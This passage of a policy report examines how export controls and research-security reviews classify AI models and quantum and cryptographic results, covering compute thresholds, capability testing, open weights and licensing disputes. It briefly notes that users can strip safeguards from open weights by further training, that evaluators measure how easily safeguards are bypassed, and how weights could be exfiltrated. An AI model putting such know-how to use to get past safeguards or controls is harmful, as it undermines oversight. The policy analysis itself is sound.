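| Three | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after the first gain would bring the successor back under the rule. It would also cover weaker models that other developers had trained by the old method with the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold can separate the two groups.

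Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of at least $100 million. That September, about two weeks before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind also do better when users give them more time to reason, but that computing happens after training, so it isn't counted in the training total.

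The same paper raises the opposite problem that, as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass any fixed threshold and regulators will spend their limited time on products far from the frontier. Both criticisms are convincing against a rule that bans or licenses models by compute alone, but less so against the EU's approach, in which compute only determines who must start testing and the developer can contest the result.

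### What tests add and where they fail

Tests measure dangerous abilities directly, so they can flag a small but capable model and clear a large harmless one. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how developers test whether a model could help with biological weapons. Evaluators ask the model to design sequences for pathogens and write matching laboratory protocols, question it on what weapon-makers need to know, and have it engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They also record how easily a user can bypass the safeguards. AI companies' capability thresholds and the government's classified benchmark for cyber abilities are based on tests like these.

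A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers did not bring out what it can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>), so they will probably record that the model can't do it. With 100 attempts, the chance is 87 percent. An attacker who can automate a thousand attempts and recognise a success is almost certain to get one. Better prompts or extra training can also raise the success rate itself, which makes a brief test even more misleading.

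A test result also applies only to the set-up the testers used. A model that fails a hacking test on its own may pass with a network-scanning program and a few more hours, so someone has to repeat the test after release to keep the classification accurate.

Sharing the evidence is also difficult. A detailed report on how a model helped with making ricin, a poison, may itself contain controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues note that many of the world's top biosecurity experts come from countries such as Canada and Britain, so an American evaluator who shows one of them such a report in the United States may be making a deemed export. A licence for this can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to carry out such tests without individual licences.

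Secrecy also makes the classification harder to check. Outsiders can recalculate a compute estimate if they know the number of parameters and training tokens, but they cannot tell whether an unpublished test was demanding. They have to trust the developer, or a government laboratory that has seen the same evidence.

### Published weights and large developers

Whether a model's weights are open or closed does not indicate how capable it is, but it determines what anyone can do about a mistake. Developers cannot recall open weights, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The case for examining a powerful model before release is therefore strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights.

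Under the American export control 4E091, a company could have needed a licence to send its model weights to one foreign data centre, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS did not control published weights because its regulations exclude published information and because a licence cannot stop people from using a file they already have. Neither reason explains why a developer should be free to publish without prior review. The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models should, though it calls a ban on open models a terrible idea.

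Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers than particular models. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing, which would apply to perhaps five to ten American companies. Accountants already measure spending, and a spending trigger doesn't become obsolete when someone invents a better training method. The law could also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as theft of secret training methods or employee sabotage.

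This seems a good way to decide who must write safety plans and accept inspections. It is much less useful for export classification, where an official must decide whether a particular file may go to a particular recipient. A large company has many harmless models, and a dangerous model is still dangerous after a small company copies it.

### False alarms and misses

Each criterion produces both kinds of error.

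| Criterion | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An ordinary model, once computing is cheap | An efficient small model, or one that relies on long reasoning in use |
| Tested capability | A model that answers test questions well but would be little help to a real attacker | A model whose abilities the testers failed to bring out, or that gains new ones after release |
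| Open weights | A weak model that anyone can download | A powerful closed model that people misuse through its ordinary service |
| Developer's size | A harmless model from a large company | A dangerous model from a small company |

The harm done by a classification error depends on what the classification leads to. If crossing a threshold only obliges a developer to run tests, a false alarm wastes some staff time and computing, so the threshold can be low. If the developer would need a licence for every foreign customer, the same mistake could shut it out of most of its market. Failing to flag a dangerous model is much more serious when its weights are open, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model when someone discovers the problem. A sensible approach would use compute or spending to choose which models to test, and require the most thorough tests before anyone publishes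 weights.

### What exactly the law controls

Lawyers can disagree about which part or use of a model an export rule covers, even when everyone agrees that the model is sensitive.

In 2025, BIS listed model weights under entry 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered "parameters", meaning any value learned during training. The E in 4E091 stands for technology, although BIS's explanation of the rule described AI models as software programs. The category matters because the deemed export rule does not cover object code. An American company may need a licence to give weights to a foreign engineer in its own office if they are technology, but may not if they are closer to object code. BIS softened the effect by exempting permanent employees of American and allied companies. Now that the rule is gone, the legal status of weights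 is again unclear.

US courts might regard model weights as expression, in which case requiring a licence to publish them could conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic instead named specific products. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the letter required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Naming a model avoids arguments about thresholds, but lawyers still dispute whether giving customers remote access to it is an export. Most customers never receive the weights and instead send requests to the developer's computers, which return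 answers.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) treated using a model differently from possessing its weights. Approved foreign data centres could let customers use models over the internet, and this would change only if data centres in the United States faced equivalent restrictions. The foreign centres still had to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to listed weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. One trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, which could be extracted in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

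Export rules can also cover a model's answers, even if they don't cover the model itself. The rules apply to technical information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if a public model gives such information to a foreign user, the developer or the company running the service could be responsible for an unlicensed export. Published information is exempt, including much of what a model repeats from its training data. But a model can combine public facts into an unpublished method, which the exemption may not cover.

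This rule would be difficult to enforce, because the developer would have to recognise a controlled answer among millions of harmless ones, know the user's nationality and work out whether the information was already public. The rule does give developers a reason to test their models and block dangerous answers, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. But it is a poor way to classify a model, because the same weights produce both controlled and uncontrolled answers.

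### The 0Y521 holding category

BIS can use a group of temporary entries, called 0Y521, to control a new technology before working out a permanent entry. The Y stands for the letter that fits the item, such as D for software (0D521) or E for technology (0E521). The Departments of Defense and State must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada.

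A 0Y521 control lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant international group. After that, BIS can renew it only if a senior official finds that the national interest requires it. If the control isn't renewed, the item drops off the list. Unlike an is-informed letter, a 0Y521 entry is public and applies to every exporter.

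BIS first used the category for AI in January 2020, when it created a 0D521 entry for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. It renewed the entry in 2021 and 2022. The entry covered only software that had every function it listed, including a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object such as a vehicle or a house, and it set no compute threshold. This excluded most commercial AI, but it also let a developer avoid the control by leaving out the graphical interface.

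A similar entry could cover closed weights with a particular dangerous ability. The one-year limit would force BIS to reconsider the description before it became badly outdated. BIS would have to describe the ability precisely enough for exporters to recognise it without telling attackers what to look for. The entry would still not apply to published weights.

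## When research, collaboration or publication goes to security review

Control lists apply to items that somebody wants to transfer, but a laboratory may so far have only a grant proposal, a new colleague, a surprising result or a draft paper. The first person to notice a danger is often a scientist with no training in export law, so universities and companies need to agree beforehand which events trigger a security review.

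### Five events that should prompt a review

| Event | Who usually notices | Whom they tell | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An item or know-how matches a control list | The researcher or the export control officer | The export control office, which applies to BIS if the transfer needs a licence | The transfer. Work among people who need no licence continues |
| A suspicious buyer or use | Sales, purchasing or shipping staff | The export control office, and BIS if doubts remain | The shipment, until the exporter has resolved the doubt or BIS has granted a licence |
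| A sensitive foreign partner or funder | The grants office or the funding agency | The university's research security staff and the funder | Usually the new award or agreement. Existing projects normally continue |
| An unexpected dangerous result | The researchers | The project leader, a security committee if there is one, and whoever can repair the weakness | In most fields nothing, unless a contract or a secrecy rule applies |
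| A planned paper or patent | The authors or their patent lawyer | The sponsor, if the contract requires it, and for patents the Patent Office | A paper seldom waits. A patent application abroad waits for permission or for six months |

The clearest rule covers suspicion about a buyer. Typical warning signs are that a customer refuses installation and training, or that a company with no laboratory orders a cooling system for quantum chips. An American exporter who sees such a sign must resolve the concern before shipping, and avoiding awkward questions does not remove that duty.

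The rule on dangerous results is the weakest, because no list can describe a discovery in advance. Scientists also have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting a worry risks months of delay that silence usually avoids. Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, proposed that the department's advisory committee on emerging technology become a place where developers could raise concerns without fear of immediate export restrictions. That seems sensible, but a committee that meets quarterly is too slow for a result that researchers plan to post next week.

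### The exemption for fundamental research

Most American university research needs no export licence because of the fundamental research exclusion. The export regulations do not apply to technology or software that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. The policy comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, in which President Reagan ordered agencies in 1985 to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use secrecy classification where national security required control.

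The exclusion covers results, though people often mistake it for a general exemption for universities. Suppose a physics group designs an amplifier for reading qubits that performs well enough to be on the control list.

- The group can discuss its own design with a Chinese doctoral student if it intends to publish the design.
- It may need a licence to ship the finished amplifier to a partner in Shanghai, because the exclusion does not cover equipment.
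- It may need a licence to show the student a manufacturer's confidential drawings, even if the project depends on them.
- It loses the exclusion if a sponsor can veto its papers or bar foreign staff. A short review in which the sponsor removes its own trade secrets or protects a patent does no harm.
- If the group decides to keep the design secret, the export regulations apply to it from then on.

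Under the last rule, a laboratory that withholds a dangerous result to protect the public takes on export duties it could have avoided by publishing. It may not need a licence, since that depends on the control list and the recipient, but someone has to check.

The exclusion also applies to companies if they intend to publish. It therefore does not cover an AI developer's secret training methods, but it may cover a paper by the same engineers.

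### Screening grant proposals

Since the exclusion keeps most research out of licensing, governments have turned to grant money as a point of control. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, announced a scheme called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST) in June 2024. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* divides it into three checks:

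1. **Transparency:** have the researchers accurately disclosed their appointments, other funding, foreign collaborations and any membership of a foreign government's talent recruitment programme?
2. **Compliance:** have they and their university met NSF's training, certification and reporting requirements?
3. **Foreseeable national security considerations:** could the research itself have a security application that calls for further review or safeguards?

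NSF began these reviews with quantum proposals in fiscal year 2025, and reviewed them only after they had passed the ordinary scientific assessment. If the review team confirms a concern under the first two checks or finds enough risk under the third, NSF staff and the university gather more information together, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF Announces New TRUST Research Security Risk Management Framework* (2024). The American Institute of Physics reported that Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security, said one response could be to move a project towards defence funding, and that this would not mean terminating it. NSF was also considering whether staff from security agencies should observe the review or join it without a vote, which caused "real concern" about letting outsiders into the assessment of proposals.

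The second phase extends the scheme to other technologies named in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to Stony Brook University's *NSF RiskMatrix*. The Act's list includes AI. NSF said it would use the quantum pilot to collect data, measure the effect on its departments and build its ability to judge security applications. Judging security applications is the hardest of these tasks, because it requires forecasting military uses rather than establishing a fact, such as whether a disclosure is missing.

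NSF had asked JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, how to make that forecast. *Supplemental Testimony* (Dabbar, 2025), given to a Senate committee, reproduces the group's March 2024 report. JASON advised against a standing list of sensitive fields because projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks. It called a project sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security", and wanted reviewers to consider how close the application was to practical use. It also warned that formal controls raise the cost of research and drive some people out of it.

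JASON thought that the lead scientist and an NSF programme officer should identify sensitive projects before outside experts review the proposals. NSF's pilot checks them after that review, which saves effort because only proposals likely to win money need a security check. But by then the outside experts have read the sensitive idea. That hardly matters for most quantum proposals, and the saving is probably worth it, but the earlier check would be better for a proposal to improve code-breaking.

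Other funders look mainly at people and partners. When Dabbar joined the US Energy Department in 2017, its rules on foreign engagement covered strategic weapons but not quantum computing or AI. The department then required staff at its national laboratories to disclose ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It barred these staff and its grant-holders from Chinese talent programmes, and drew up a matrix showing which technologies they could work on with those four countries.

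Canada has used a simpler test since May 2024. Its federal funding agencies refuse a grant if the project would advance a listed technology and any researcher named on it has ties to a listed foreign organisation. Both AI and quantum science are on the technology list, and the organisations are mostly Chinese, Russian and Iranian institutions linked to their countries' armed forces or security services. Applicants can check both lists before applying. However, a team with no such ties passes the test no matter what it proposes to build, whereas NSF's third check could in principle catch a dangerous project from an entirely American team.

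Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, students and researchers of many nationalities need a government certificate before they can get a visa to work in certain sensitive subjects. Their work has to wait for the certificate because they cannot enter the country without it.

### Walker-Munro's case against "dual use"

These schemes support part of Walker-Munro's 2025 argument that "dual use" is too blunt a test for research. Under the Canadian and Energy Department rules, officials check who will receive the knowledge. Walker-Munro makes the same point about the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. In these cases, officials restrict a recipient without first deciding whether a technology is dual-use.

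For the research that remains, Walker-Munro offers three alternatives.

The first replaces the label with two questions from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe: how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and how deeply armed forces and the civilian economy have each built the technology into their work. Walker-Munro applies them to quantum computing, where the two uses look alike but military integration is still low. He concludes that governments should monitor the field closely while letting researchers publish and collaborate more or less freely.

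The second is a graduated response rather than a choice between banning and allowing. The model is Germany, where universities and research institutes have committees for ethics in security-relevant research. Research is security-relevant if third parties could misuse it to harm such things as life, health, freedom, property or the environment. It is "of concern" if misuse could be immediate or the damage significant. A physicist can take a worrying result to a panel of fellow academics, who may suggest safeguards and let the work continue.

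The third gives international standards bodies a larger role. Walker-Munro concedes that these bodies have little power to enforce their standards and that states ignore standards that conflict with their interests. The evidence for the other two is also thin. Nobody has studied whether the German committees would work in other countries. The paper presents all three as starting points for debate.

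The strongest reply to Walker-Munro's scheme is that it would make the law less certain. An exporter who guesses wrong can go to prison, so people must be able to work out in advance what the law restricts. A list with thresholds makes that easier than a judgement about integration or potential damage, on which two universities could reach opposite results for the same project. University panels would also have to judge military uses that the armed forces keep secret.

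Another problem with the worked example is that it rates quantum computing as a whole. It finds publication fairly safe, but the field includes both papers on simulating molecules and papers on breaking encryption. A test that treats them alike is no more precise than the label it replaces. JASON's advice to judge each project avoids this problem and fits well with the German committees. Using lists for exports and judging research project by project looks like the best combination. Kop (2026) reaches a similar position in *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* under the name "security-sufficient openness", with denial as the default only in a few "red-zone" areas.

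### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office screens patent applications, including those for private inventions, and shows the sensitive ones to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.

The order lasts up to a year, and the office renews it each year for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. The inventor can ask for permission to tell particular people, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. To keep inventors from avoiding the screening, the law also forbids them to file abroad for six months after the American application unless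 they get a licence.

About 5,900 patent secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2020, up from about 5,100 ten years earlier, and the total has since passed 6,000. The patent office receives several hundred thousand applications a year. In a typical year it issues only roughly a hundred new orders, and it lifts fewer than it issues. Many of the orders cover work that the government paid for, but some apply to private inventors who didn't know their work was sensitive.

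The system screens only patent applications, so it misses inventions that people post on the internet without seeking a patent. It can also act after an invention is already public. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an identification method by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, three computer scientists in Israel who had already presented it at conferences. The office soon withdrew the order. The method used a zero-knowledge proof, the kind of technique Google's researchers used in 2026 to support a withheld result.

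### The cryptography dispute, 1977 to 1985

By then, academic cryptographers had been arguing with the US government for a decade. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting encryption papers at international meetings might break arms export rules. The NSA said the employee had acted alone. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Martin Hellman presented two students' work at a conference that autumn to spare the students the legal risk.

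In 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the office lifted them within months. Two years later NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had proposed to NSF. Adleman objected because he feared the NSA would control publication, and NSF eventually provided the money.

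The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would damage research. Some authors took part for a while, but the practice faded as the field grew and spread abroad.

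The government's broader response was the 1985 directive on fundamental research, which left officials with secrecy classification for research the government owns or controls, and persuasion for nearly everything else. Constitutional limits on restricting publication had a similar effect. The open research that followed produced much of the encryption that now protects the internet, so Davida's side had the stronger argument. That record supports publishing new ciphers more strongly than it supports publishing working attacks on encryption already in use.

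### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the competition, had advanced it to the third round because of its strong performance.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had promised.

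Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, asked academics whether it was sound, and gave advance copies to the US government and to industry. It published on 28 July and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. HAWK was a candidate until 29 July, according to the conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST now lists it as withdrawn by its own team. No official ordered any of these steps. Full publication put no one at risk, because nobody used HAWK to protect real data, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

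Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that it could still be secure but would then be too inefficient to compete. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also quotes Ducas as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The announcement may have helped that person, but the episode suggests that the attack would not have stayed secret for long.

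The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, so a laboratory that screens only its cryptographers' projects would have missed the work. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. The model took a week to produce a second result, on a weakened version of a common cipher, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Reviewers may therefore have to decide how to handle an alarming claim before anyone knows whether it is true.

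Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a practical attack on a system already in use, and said academia, government and industry needed to help answer it. The December disclosures about encryption now in use have made that question urgent.

### Google's withheld circuits

Google's researchers faced a harder case because elliptic-curve encryption is so widely used. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recounts finding a way to break it with about a tenth of the quantum computing resources previously needed, then meeting resistance to publishing for the first time. The worry was that some companies, especially hardware makers, could not replace their encryption in time, so the details might help attackers more than defenders. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer "within years" between 10 and 50 percent.

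As a compromise, Babbush and colleagues published the resources the attack would need in March 2026 but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations that would carry it out. One version needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Defenders could use these figures to plan, but an attacker would still have to design the circuits.

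Unsupported figures could have caused panic among cryptocurrency holders or met with disbelief, so the team backed its figures with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof covers the attack's most resource-intensive subroutine, from which others can calculate the resources needed for the whole attack.

1. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit, so that they cannot swap it for another one later.
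2. A public program derives about 9,000 random test inputs from the circuit itself, which keeps the researchers from choosing easy ones.
3. The program runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations.
4. The proof shows that the program ran to the end without finding an error, and reveals the counts but not the circuit.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a hundred would have less than one chance in 10<sup>39</sup> of passing 9,024 tests, assuming the checking program has no faults. In April the security company Trail of Bits showed that Google's program did have faults. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that staff made a false proof reporting better figures than Google's on every measure, and that Google's program accepted it. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims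 stood. Outsiders who check such a proof have to trust software instead of the scientists, so the software needs its own review.

The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, having worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open project that accepts circuits from anyone, had gone below Google's figures. The table gives the subroutine's resource requirements.

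| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, March, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, June, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, June, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail*, September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The teams count in slightly different ways, so small gaps between their results mean little. Still, the best public circuit now appears to beat both secret ones.

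Google's researchers disagree about how to disclose quantum vulnerabilities. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to follow Google's method, which included talking to the US government before release. They described this as consultation, not a request for permission. Gidney, a co-author of the paper, concluded two months later that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a solution but keeping it secret attracts people to the problem, shows them it can be solved, and lets a hostile government know whose researchers to threaten.

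Gidney seems right about this case. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, an attack would need nearly 500,000 physical qubits, and Google's Willow processor has 105. Nobody could therefore have used the circuits in the two months they stayed secret. Google itself does not plan to finish replacing its vulnerable encryption until 2029. With ordinary software flaws, a maintainer can often write a repair within weeks, and a short embargo protects users until they install it. HAWK's designers needed no more than the weeks from June to the end of July. For elliptic-curve encryption, a useful embargo would have had to last for years, while outside researchers worked on the same problem.

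## How disputed licences and investments move up through government

Companies apply to BIS for an American export licence, but BIS often has to share the decision. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), gave the Departments of Defense, State and Energy the right to review any application and set out a series of committees to settle their disagreements. The order is still the basis of the procedure. Governments review investments separately, because a foreign company can obtain a technology by buying the firm that makes it.

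### The first 39 days

*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation in force in March 2026, gives BIS nine days from registering a complete application to check the exporter's classification and ask for anything missing. Within that time, BIS must also approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to the other departments.

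*Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, a 2021 Bass, Berry & Sims article by Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, describes what each department looks for. Defense asks whether the export would strengthen a foreign military. Energy considers nuclear uses, and State considers relations with the destination country. Commerce knows the market, including whether a foreign rival sells an equivalent product. If one does, a refusal may lose an American firm the sale without stopping the buyer from getting the equivalent.

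Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection.

These time limits pause while the applicant answers questions, while the government consults a foreign government under an agreement that requires it, and during a pre-licence check, in which officials verify that the buyer is genuine and reliable.

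### From the Operating Committee to the President

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, and any department that loses there can appeal.

| Who decides | Members | Method | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Civil servants from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | The chair normally decides after hearing the departments | 14 days after recommendations are due | 5 days |
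| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the same departments | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | None | Decides personally | No deadline | None |

Commerce chairs all three committees. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend without a vote. The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it became part of the State Department in 1999. This left four voters, so a tie is possible. According to Kim, a tie in the Advisory Committee leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place.

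The chair of the Operating Committee is a Commerce employee who is supposed to act neutrally, like a judge. Kim explains that civil servants should apply existing rules and leave policy changes to the political appointees above them. Congress made an exception in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Operating Committee may decide cases on "emerging or foundational technology" by majority vote, according to the text on GovInfo.

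A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign a department's appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any later appeal. These requirements discourage departments from appealing over small matters. Kim reports that about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. At those rates, the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would have produced about 305 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals.

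The exporter can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but it doesn't hear the departments' discussion and cannot appeal to the higher committees. If BIS intends to refuse the licence, it must notify the exporter within five days and explain why, as far as national security allows. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department.

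### A disputed quantum computer

Suppose an American company wants to export a quantum computer to a research institute in Singapore. The computer has 100 qubits and a C-NOT error of 8 in 10,000, so entry 4A906 covers it. Singapore is one of the countries for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges applications case by case. Reviewers must assess the risk that the export would add to the military potential of a country such as China (BIS, 2024).

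In this invented case, the institute has a joint project with a Chinese university. Defense and Energy want to refuse the licence. Commerce and State would grant it on condition that the university's staff have no access to the hardware. The table gives the latest date the rules allow for each step.

| Day | Latest date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February 2027 | BIS registers the application |
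| 9 | 10 February | BIS refers it to the other departments |
| 39 | 12 March | State recommends approval with the condition, and Defense and Energy recommend denial |
| 53 | 26 March | The Operating Committee's chair approves the licence with the condition |
| 58 | 31 March | Defense appeals |
| 69 | 11 April | The Advisory Committee splits two to two, so the chair's decision stands |
| 74 | 16 April | The Secretary of Defense appeals |
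| 85 | 27 April | Energy changes sides, and the Review Board approves the licence by three votes to one |
| 90 | 2 May | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the President |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, which is the government's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. A 20-day pre-licence check in Singapore would move the last date to 22 May. The computer cannot leave the country in the meantime, and the wait could be much longer because the President has no deadline.

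The Operating Committee might instead be able to decide this case by majority at the first vote, because BIS cited the 2018 Act's section on emerging technology when it listed quantum computers. But the departments are split two to two, so there would be no majority, and the Act has no rule for a tie.

### Processing times in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process licence applications in 2023. BIS puts the average at 60 days for 2024, and its *Annual Report to Congress* gives 62 days for 2025. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, though the administration's critics usually compare 2023 with 2025, as the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) does. The *Annual Report to Congress* calls the 2025 average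 expeditious and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews.

The average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that officials set aside for a year doesn't count until they decide it, so the average can look normal while a backlog grows. Exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by CSIS, a Washington research institute, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. More than half had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood.

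Only 31 companies gave substantive answers to the CSIS survey. Most were large semiconductor firms, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. Companies that mainly exported to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, so difficult Chinese cases explain only part of the delay. Industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* also show an average wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain.

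A staff shortage is one possible cause. *Export Controls* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS's licensing arm had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. But staffing can't be the whole explanation, since an office of about the same size worked much faster in 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 applications, a quarter more than in 2025.

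Pre-licence checks explain even less, since BIS completed only 54 in fiscal year 2025, about one for every 565 applications. More likely, senior officials are holding cases back. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from BIS's leadership.

### Decisions outside the committees

The dispute committees may no longer work as the regulation describes. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether BIS was regularly convening the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee, and whether Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was personally reviewing applications. Anonymous sources quoted by Marine Link said that BIS staff had trouble getting approval from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies. If the committees rarely meet,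 a dispute can remain unresolved without anyone formally deciding against the exporter.

Problems with the committees began before the current administration. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. They found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said the conditions were repetitive or irrelevant to the export. BIS may have been right about the wording, but the other departments had accepted those exports on the understanding that the conditions would apply.

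GAO also found that officials sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS would then share more information about the buyer. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a secret website that few people at the other departments can use. Some disputes therefore reach the Operating Committee because officials want those reports.

BIS can also bypass the committees by acting without an application. It sent its June 2026 is-informed letter on two of Anthropic's AI models without interagency review, and Kessler told a House committee that none was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments' objections don't always stop chip approvals. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet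 officials and intelligence agencies.

### Foreign buyers of American companies

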